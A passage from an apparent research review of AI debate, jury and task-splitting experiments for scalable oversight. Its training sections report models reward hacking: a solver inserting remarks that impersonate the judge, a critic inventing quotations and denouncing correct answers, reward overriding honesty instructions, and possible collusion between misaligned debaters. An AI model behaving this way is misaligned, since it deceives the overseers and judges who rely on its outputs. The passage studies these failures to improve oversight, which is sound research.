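Rahman and colleagues had found model judges more promising. After debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as people. When they gave it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their human participants, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Prior knowledge may again explain part of this, since a model playing a sceptic has still been trained on the scientific literature.

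### Juries

Voudouris and colleagues proposed diverse juries as a defence against debaters who exploit a judge's errors. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury, and voting looked best for human judges. After the experiments, they grouped judges who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it.

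Most of this improvement came from reading the debate. In the three experiments these judges came from, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after reading it. If three such people make independent errors, their majority will be right about 63 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed result. Voting also helped little when most members of a group had started with the false general belief. The majority in these groups was right only 41.7 per cent of the time after the debate.

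In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before and 62.2 per cent after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 per cent. People who discussed a debate with two language models improved by 3 points, which could be chance.

The model juries had three or seven members, and the researchers gave a true general belief to either a bare majority or a bare minority. When all the members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting produced no significant gain, and seven members did no better than three. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Members in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority. When the jury had to agree, the rates were 54 and 5 per cent.

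Under this pressure to conform, jurors in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In three-member Claude juries, they gave up right answers 25.8 per cent of the time and wrong answers 17.7 per cent. In seven-member juries, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. The minority members who were right had been more confident on average, so low confidence doesn't explain why they gave way. If this difference reflects how persuasive the answers were, it counts against Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

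The evidence for that reading is weak. Once Carro and colleagues controlled for confidence, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The copies may also have held the planted false beliefs more firmly than the planted true ones. In juries that mixed five different models, the pattern reversed, and members who were wrong changed their minds more often than members who were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed juries from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. This supports the case for diversity, but the mixed juries also had different personalities written into their instructions, so either the models or the personalities could explain the result.

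### Why the results differ

Debate has helped most when it gave the judge evidence that the judge lacked and could trust. A quotation from a hidden story can settle a dispute, and the scientific sources in the COVID-19 debates could at least support one side. Judges in the study by Carro and colleagues had no such evidence, and the human judges ended with 57.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 84 per cent for the experienced judges of hidden stories. Irving and colleagues had required that debaters be unable to forge the evidence they reveal, but in a debate about Concorde with no sources, a debater can invent it.

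How much a debate helps also depends on what the judge already knows. Suppose the honest side wins 70 per cent of debates. A judge who would otherwise have guessed between two answers gains 20 percentage points in accuracy by relying on the debate, but one who was already right 85 per cent of the time loses 15. This may be why so many capable models gained nothing as judges of debates about facts they had probably seen before.

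The effect of the ability gap is less clear. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best with a moderate gap. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and Gemma may be too far behind to follow the argument. But people are presumably the furthest behind on these topics, and they did benefit. Perhaps debate helps when the judge knows much less than the debaters but is still good at weighing arguments. A single ability score can't separate knowledge from that skill.

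Finally, some forms of consultancy are easier for debate to beat than others. Suppose a model knows the answer to 90 per cent of the questions, and the judge believes whatever a consultant says. If the researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, the judge will be right half the time. If the consultant may argue for the answer it thinks is right, the judge will be right 90 per cent of the time. A debate that the honest side wins 75 per cent of the time beats the first kind of consultancy and loses to the second. Elasky and colleagues used the second kind, which is the harder test with today's models. We would learn little from it about a model that chose its answers in order to deceive.

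### The case for fewer, deeper tests

Most of these studies collect many quick judgments and look for a difference in averages. Barnes and colleagues began this way but gave it up, arguing that if debate works as the theory predicts, honesty should have a large and systematic advantage. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes, and everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. They worked with a small group of people on questions they understood well, fixed each failure and tried again. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to test it on harder questions, bring in outside testers and offer a bounty to anyone who could break it.

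An effect this large is easy to detect. If the judge were tossing a coin, honesty would win 18 or more debates out of 20 only about once in 5,000 tries. A study would need about 500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between debate and consultancy in Carro and colleagues' final results. Repeated practice also separates errors that judges can learn to avoid from those they can't. Bowman thought it was still unclear whether people have blind spots that no amount of training would remove, and a quick online study can't settle that.

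Deep tests also resemble training more closely, because a trained debater will look for the judge's weak points. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their assigned debates measure average performance, not the worst case. Today's models may also be unusually bad at lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold. Honesty's advantage in these experiments may therefore exist partly because the models were trained to be truthful, and it might shrink against a model with practice at lying.

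In a deep test, members of a small team may share the same assumptions and miss the same tricks. Barnes told Filan in an interview that she did not expect human trials to give strong assurance that a protocol is safe for powerful systems, because people might fail to find a winning lie that a more capable debater would find. She hoped for principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies, and saw human trials as a way to discover those classes.

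## Experiments that train models to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so the most direct test is to reward models for winning debates and see what they learn. They may learn which arguments fool the judge, but training could also teach the honest side to expose tricks that an untrained debater would miss.

Researchers can check whether the judge's verdicts stay accurate during training and whether the debaters' opening answers become more accurate. In 2026, one team found that the opening answers can improve while the verdicts get worse.

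### A digit that the judge can barely see

The 2018 debate paper by Irving and colleagues included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see the whole image. One names the correct digit and the other names a false one. They then take turns revealing single pixels from the pen stroke until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a neural network that the team had trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen stroke pixels.

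| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change its claim | Honest wins, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to a digit makes most of the difference. Without that rule, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so it can aim for a 3 or an 8 depending on what the honest debater reveals. If the liar has to commit to an 8, the honest debater can choose pixels that would be out of place in an 8. The liar won mostly by claiming an 8 or a 9, such as by passing off a 5 as an 8. The honest debater could have refuted this by showing a blank pixel where an 8 has ink, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only stroke pixels.

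The game only weakly resembles an argument in language, because a revealed pixel is always genuine, whereas a judge of ordinary arguments has to decide which statements to believe. The debaters also weren't trained, but chose each pixel by trying out 10,000 possible continuations against the judge. The results therefore approximate how well honesty does under strong play, but they don't show whether training would lead a model to play that way.

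### Self-play on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan (2023) trained language models to debate, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain. Its debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They argued about QuALITY stories, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts so that its stated confidence better matched how often it was right.

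The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then debated copies of themselves over several rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of the same debate. The reward r for a speech was the confidence that the judge would be expected to have in that side at the end. The model learned to prefer the first speech with probability

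P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂))),

where γ sets how much a difference in confidence matters. If γ is 10, speeches that earn 80 and 60 per cent confidence give a preference of 88 per cent, while speeches that earn 61 and 60 per cent give one of only 52 per cent. The standard version of this method records which speech was better but not by how much.

After the debaters were trained, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate, far too large a gain to be due to chance. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. The judge's small gain in accuracy came from a large gain in the debaters' skill at winning. Two versions trained with slightly different rewards beat the imitation-only model 76 and 79 per cent of the time, and the final version beat both.

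The researchers also let the judge read two consultancies side by side, one for each answer. Neither consultant had seen the other's case. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides rather than from rebuttals.

This experiment couldn't make the debaters more honest, because one of them always had to defend a false answer and training rewarded persuasion equally on either side. It showed that when both debaters improved, the one defending the true answer benefited slightly more, in a setting where that debater could quote the story.

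### Debaters who choose their own answers

In two experiments from 2026, the judge had all the information the debaters had, and the debaters were not assigned answers to defend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports one, run at Google DeepMind. A separate team ran a smaller one with open models. In both, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges it. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, trained by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

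The smaller experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B for the debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Each run took about 100 training steps, with 512 debates per step, on the harder questions from a set of competition problems. The team compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone, one that rewarded her for convincing the judge and one that rewarded her for correct answers. Her accuracy rose in every run. With Llama, the weaker judge, debate did better than rewarding her for convincing the judge but worse than rewarding her for correct answers. With Qwen itself as the judge, the methods did about equally well because that judge was already right almost every time.

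In a longer version of the debate, where Bob spoke last, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. He sometimes called a solution correct in his first turn and denounced it in his last, when Alice could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Alice kept improving because the training method compared eight answers to the same question with one another. Suppose four answers are right and four are wrong, and Bob is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The average reward is 12.5 per cent. Right answers still score 7.5 percentage points above the average and wrong answers 7.5 below, so training makes Alice more likely to answer correctly. Alice would stop improving if Bob's attacks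 became equally effective against right and wrong answers.

The evidence is thin because the team reported one run of each kind and put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the team limited how long the model could reason.

### Reward hacking with and without a critic

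Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, like those in a selective American school competition. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself, slightly more than the debaters could at the start, but the debaters soon overtook it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the baseline, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the same judge scored Alice's solution without a critic.

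The experiment was designed to measure reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring. To detect it, the researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 correct solutions and 10 incorrect ones. The coefficient is then 0.63. If Alice learns to sound so convincing that the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 incorrect ones, her average reward rises from 75 to 96 per cent, but the coefficient falls to 0.20.

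In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less informative, and her accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. She had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such remarks, and by 60 per cent almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

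With Bob in the game, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On a task with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

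Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with a standard RLAIF baseline. The evidence comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or instructions, and a single run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent.

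The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and half of each batch trained Bob, so Alice changed more slowly. This might explain some of her steadiness, but probably not all of it, because matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both debaters had largely stopped improving about 40 per cent of the way through training.

Simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, Alice learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline. When she had to set out her work in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. In another experiment, with a fifth of the training data, Alice's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new questions better than her skill at mathematics, which helps to explain why hacking is so easy to learn. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses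 on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### The limits that debate needed

Debate reduced hacking only after the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post with the same title as the paper, add that Alice's accuracy collapsed during training. Penalties for critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this, but a short limit may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

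To test debate with a weaker judge, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline now broke down faster. A single critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with a single critique and the ordinary judge.

The debates themselves were less encouraging. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations. The judge had Alice's solution and could have checked the quotations, but Bob easily swayed it when she had no chance to reply. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when her reply was included.

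All the judges in these training experiments were models. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly didn't help weaker models, and they take their results as a warning against fully automated training. Kenton and colleagues show that a weaker model can remain a useful judge under training pressure, at least when each problem has one definite answer. They expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on subjective tasks.

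### What the debaters learn about honesty

The original design never forces a debater to lie, because both debaters may give the same answer. In the mathematics debates, however, Bob earns a higher reward whenever the judge rejects Alice's solution, even if it is correct. If three quarters of her solutions are correct, then in three quarters of the debates he can win only by misleading the judge.

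Kenton and colleagues tried telling Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when his reward had overridden his instructions and he behaved just like a Bob who had been told to attack. In other runs they told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Her reward later overrode this instruction too, and she solved the problems with a similar peak accuracy to before. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive through training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

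Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training and want it to have survived the strongest attack available, fair or not. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate works only if both sides are trying to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

But Alice and Bob share one set of weights, so the model that learns to solve problems as Alice also learns to bluff as Bob. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a model rewarded for cheating on coding tests might become more willing to cheat in general. Rewarding a model for fabricated criticism could have a similar effect, and measuring Alice's accuracy in mathematics wouldn't reveal it. Training two separate models would keep the bluffing out of Alice's weights but take twice the memory.

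The researchers also tested whether Bob could win by telling the truth. They kept Alice fixed and trained him using the correct answers. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. But he improved only slowly when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Either way, a critic that could recognise the truth struggled to convince the judge of it. This counts against the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least with this judge.

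### Whether the critic has to learn too

In the theory of debate, Bob improves along with Alice and keeps finding her new weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues' early trials support this, since critics that didn't learn gave results no better than the baseline. But in another 2026 experiment, improving both debaters was no better, within the margin of error, than improving Alice against a fixed critic. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini on coding, logic puzzles and formal proofs, and imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Extra rounds of debate did reduce judge hacking where it occurred.

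The difference may come from the method. Choosing the best of many responses can find only tricks that the model already produces fairly often, while reinforcement learning can gradually build up tricks that were very rare at first. A fixed critic may therefore handle best-of-many selection but fail against reinforcement learning. If a fixed critic turned out to be enough in full training as well, developers could avoid teaching a model to bluff, but they would also have much less reason to make debate a contest.

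### Training the prover-estimator protocol

None of these experiments used the newer protocols that come with proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions, with a more capable model in place of the human judge. In line with the theory, they updated Bob more often (every iteration) than Alice (every five iterations). They trained the smallest model for at most 100 iterations, so Alice received at most 20 updates.

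Neither Alice nor Bob clearly learned anything. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, although the researchers trained him directly on the stand-in judge's verdicts. Alice's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, her sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50 per cent. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days.

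In their abstract, Guan and Hou conclude that agents adopt strategies that "exploit estimator weaknesses" and that the protocol's incentives don't suit this kind of training. But Alice barely changed during training, so she can't have learned to exploit anyone. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and learning failed even without adversarial arguments. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to get started with weak models, but it doesn't show what capable models would learn from it.

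### Criticising the criticism of a proof

A related method is already used in large-scale training for mathematics. In work by Shao and colleagues (2025), one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Li and colleagues call this "debate-like". It reflects the concern that criticisms can be flawed too, which was one reason Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

A chain of critics becomes a debate only if their rewards are opposed and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose the first critic claims that a proof divides by zero in its third line, and the second replies that an earlier line rules this out. If developers reward each critic for matching an expert's assessment of the proof, neither gains by misleading anyone, and the second critic checks the first one's work. If they instead reward the second critic more whenever a judge sides with it against the first,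 it has the same incentive to bluff as Bob does. Success with the first kind of reward would show that models can learn to check criticism, but it wouldn't test whether honest critics beat dishonest ones.

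## Experiments on splitting hard tasks into small ones

Amplification depends on a team of limited workers doing better than any one of them alone. Researchers have tested this with small models on puzzles, with people who each see only part of a task, and more recently with large language models. A team's performance depends largely on how much each worker needs to know about the rest of the task.

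### Five algorithmic tasks

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues ran the amplification loop on five puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule that moves each of 64 positions to another position, and must compute where a given position ends up after up to 63 moves. The other four involve evaluating a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over a pattern of inputs, finding the label that belongs to a group of connected points, and finding the shortest distance between two points in a network.

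A short program takes the place of the human expert. To find where position 5 goes in 40 moves, the program queries the model for where it goes in 20 moves, then for where the resulting position goes in 20 more. The untrained model can't answer either query, but the program can look up single moves, so the two together can handle questions about two or three moves. Once the model has learned those answers, they can handle four to seven moves, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

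For shortest paths, the program asks the model for a good first step, because the halfway point is unknown and the problem can't be split in half. It compares this step with an alternative, sometimes a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever the model rates as closer to the destination. Each round of training can therefore improve slightly on the model's earlier guesses.

The researchers never showed the model the correct answer to a full question, but it learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that splits questions, depending on the task. This difference would matter a great deal if a person did the splitting, although Christiano and colleagues expected realistic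 tasks to need many more examples.

Errors built up a little from level to level. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was at the level below, because the team needed several sub-answers to all be correct. The loop was still stable on these puzzles.

For every puzzle, the researchers already knew a guaranteed way to split the question. They acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

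### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ought, the research organisation that studied factored cognition, asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. Ought wanted to find out what strategies people come up with when they don't have to follow a tree of questions (Ought, 2018).

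In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that the players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players spent an average of 72 minutes on each, but the time was spread unevenly, and 15 of the 40 chains had at most five players. Many problems therefore got less time than a single programmer might have needed.

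The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. One line of their code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the error was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only one in the eighth decimal place, which still counted as a failure.

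One participant described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading it. They made the most progress when a previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to label their notes so others could tell what to skip. A reader suggested devoting one turn in every few entirely to tidying up.

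Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. They didn't time the same people working alone, and practised teams might do better. An amplified team could also be far larger, so most of its members could organise information for the others. But the 41-player chain shows that adding workers doesn't help if each has too little time to understand the faulty part.

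### Judging one step of an argument

In 2019 Ought turned to tree-shaped tasks, in which each person sees only one sub-question. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. A judge saw either the main claim with its sub-claims, or one sub-claim with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

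Of the 49 arguments, 24 were for true claims. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims.

These figures are too favourable, because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results. With another plausible setting, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. The experiment also doesn't show that the additional splitting helped. When the judges saw the main claim directly with its quotations, nine of the 11 accepted claims were true.

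Requiring every step to pass becomes a serious problem in larger trees. The arguments averaged about four steps, and judges accepted ten of 24 true claims. If the steps pass independently, each one passes about 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, judges would accept a true claim with a 20-step argument less than 2 per cent of the time. Ought hoped to build much deeper trees, which would need far more consistent judges.

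Experts lost information when they had to turn a review into short quotations. To support the false claim that a film featured high-school activists, one expert quoted phrases that called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Ebert, the reviewer, meant immature adults. Readers of the whole review could tell this from scattered remarks, including one that a character had graduated from college, but no short quotation made it clear. Critics also couldn't quote something that was missing, so if the evidence didn't support part of a claim, they could see the gap but couldn't point it out to the judge.

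True claims had a similar problem. A review might praise a film through two paragraphs of description without any one sentence that praises it. Ought proposed larger trees and written explanations from critics as remedies but had not yet tested them.

### Summaries of summaries

Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI split up the task of summarising whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could give feedback on a single step without reading the rest of the book, which is the main attraction of splitting tasks for oversight.

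The method produced sensible summaries of entire books, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5 per cent of books. The model's summaries often read more like a list of events than a coherent account. This is a natural result of summarising a passage before its importance is clear. Suppose each summary is a tenth as long as its source. A 100,000-word novel then needs three levels of summary to reach 100 words. If a seemingly minor clue has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each level, it has a one in eight chance of reaching the final summary, even if the plot depends on it.

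### A million moves without an error

Long chains of steps are difficult for language models even when no single step is hard. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports that a model made more mistakes on arithmetic problems as the brackets became more deeply nested. A correct answer required every step to be right. The model also produced more malformed expressions, such as ones with unbalanced brackets.

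Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues overcame this problem on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole sequence usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

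Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which saw only what it needed for that move. For every move, they collected answers from copies of the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. To reduce the shared errors that voting can't correct, they also threw out badly formatted answers, on the theory that a model that makes a formatting error may have made a reasoning error too. Relatively small models without extended reasoning completed the whole task.

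If the model chooses the right move with probability p, and all its errors favour the same wrong move, the vote is correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose p is 99 per cent. Without voting, a mistake is likely within the first 100 moves. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 34 per cent. With a lead of four, it is about 99 per cent, and each move needs only slightly more than four answers on average. An agent that made 100 moves at a time would get them all right only 37 per cent of the time, so voting on its answers would be much less effective.

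As with juries, voting works here only if the right move is at least as likely as any wrong one at every one of the million positions. Meyerson and colleagues also assumed someone had already defined the steps, and they call finding good ways to split a task an open question.

The researchers acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a long task reliably. The result is strong evidence that a team can be far more reliable than its members, but weaker evidence that a team can solve problems whose method is unknown, which Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubted.

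The puzzle also avoids the loss of context that hurt Ought's judges. An agent needs to know very little about how the disks reached their current positions. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a long history makes a model less reliable, so leaving it out is an advantage.

### Teams and single agents with equal computing power

A team of five models may beat one model simply because it uses five times as much computation. In a fair comparison, the single model gets the same amount of computation, either to reason for longer or to answer several times and take a majority vote.

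Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking text on questions that require linking several facts. The single agents did as well as the teams or better. They also found that some apparent advantages of teams came from flaws in the benchmarks and in how commercial services enforce thinking budgets, particularly for Gemini 2.5.

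They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M a message that one team member writes after reading C. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C provides about Y, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

A message passed between agents can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A single agent that uses everything it reads perfectly therefore has an advantage over a team with the same budget. Real models don't use long texts perfectly, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly or when the team has a larger budget. The Towers of Hanoi is an extreme example, because each message contains everything the next agent needs and nothing that might distract it.

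Other comparisons favour teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares methods at their best settings for a given budget and finds that teams use computing power more efficiently than single agents. The best method was mixture-of-agents, in which some models draft answers and others combine them.

*PACE* (2026), which pools results from many comparisons, suggests that any advantage is small. In one set of experiments with comparable budgets, mixture-of-agents was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among a single model's answers, and debate was 1.3 points more accurate. In these debates, models read one another's answers and revised their own, without a judge or opposing rewards. In another set, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, teams beat a single answer from one model in 42 per cent of comparisons, but a majority vote in only 25 per cent. That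 set is biased against teams because the single-model scores are the best from several entries.

In most of these teams, every member works on the whole question instead of a piece of it. They test whether discussion helps, which is only part of what amplification needs. *WybeCoder* (2026) tests splitting more directly. Its models write programs and proofs that the programs are correct, either working through the task in sequence or splitting it into subgoals for several agents. Splitting was clearly better for Gemini 3 but worse for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

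Working in sequence was especially efficient when computing power was limited. On larger sorting programs, the team kept improving its code over hundreds of model calls, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. Software could check the finished proofs in every case, so the differences suggest that a reliable check isn't enough to make splitting worthwhile.

### When the parts affect one another

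Transit plans are hard to split because a change to one part can make another part worse. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) studied this problem with nine robots on a 16-by-16 grid. Each robot had to reach a goal without hitting a wall or another robot. A plan's score was the sum of the robots' arrival times, plus 100 for each collision and at least 100 extra for each robot that didn't arrive, so lower scores were better. The researchers calculated the best possible plan in advance, so they knew exactly how far each result was from it.

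The experiment compared one agent that controlled all nine robots with a team of three agents that controlled three robots each. A third setup ran three copies of the single agent in parallel and kept the best answer in each round. All the agents were copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. In the team, each agent searched for better routes for its own robots, and a coordinator calculated how each proposal would change the cost of the complete plan. When the coordinator found a collision between two agents' robots, it told both agents, and each could then see the route of the other agent's robot.

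The table gives average results for two maps. The "excess cost" is a plan's cost minus the cost of the best possible plan, which was 144 on the first map and 147 on the second.

| Method | Runs without collisions or undelivered robots | Excess cost (map 1, map 2) | Search time in seconds (map 1, map 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 39 of 40 | 12.0, 19.5 | 613, 538 |
| Three single agents in parallel | 37 of 40 | 18.9, 21.6 | 326, 326 |
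| Team, one agent's change per round | 40 of 40 | 5.9, 7.2 | 481, 482 |
| Team, best combination of changes | 40 of 40 | 5.4, 12.8 | 340, 310 |
| Team without information about other agents' robots | 2 of 20 | 313.1, 181.4 | 326, 178 |

Parallel search was faster than the basic team, but the team found better plans. When the coordinator could accept several agents' changes at once, after checking their combined effect, the team was about as fast as parallel search on the first map and slightly faster on the second.

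The budgets differed. On the first map, the basic team averaged 47 answers and $0.23 per run, while the single agent averaged 28 answers and $0.16. Ilin and Richtárik were not trying to save money, and they compare a team to a construction crew that costs more than one builder but finishes sooner. Their results show that dividing the work can produce better plans, but not that it is the best use of a fixed budget.

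The team's advantage grew on a larger task with 18 robots on two separate floors. The single agent took about twice as long as the basic team, and its typical plan had twice the excess cost. But this task was an easy case for a team, because robots on different floors could never meet and the researchers had already assigned each agent to one floor.

The team almost always failed when its agents had no information about each other's robots. On the first map, every robot reached its goal, and the routes would have been close to the best possible if collisions had not counted. In six of ten runs, every agent soon had the best routes for its own three robots, so none had a reason to change anything, and the collisions remained. Information about a single collision could be enough to fix this. In one run with the full team, two robots were due to pass through each other. One agent moved its robot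 to a different route of the same length, which left its own score unchanged but improved the whole plan's score from 244 to 144, where lower is better.

Ilin and Richtárik also prove a bound on how quickly such a team improves. If Δ₀ is the excess cost at the start, the expected excess after K rounds is at most

(1 − α)ᴷ Δ₀ + B/α, where α = μq/κ.

Here μ measures how much of the remaining excess the agents could remove if each changed only its own part, and q is the share of the available improvement that they find. The coordinator must divide the parts into κ groups so that changes within a group can't interfere. B depends on how badly the agents misjudge their effects on one another. On the first map, μ was 0.43, q about 0.66 and κ 3, so α was about 0.09. In practice the team improved much faster than this, because its members' changes conflicted less often than in the worst case.

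More work by each agent raises q, but it can't remove the part of the limit caused by misjudging effects on others. In a simulated task without language models, all 2,000 runs reached the best solution when the agents had exact information about these effects, and none of 2,000 runs did without it. When the information was wrong enough, giving the agents more time made almost no difference.

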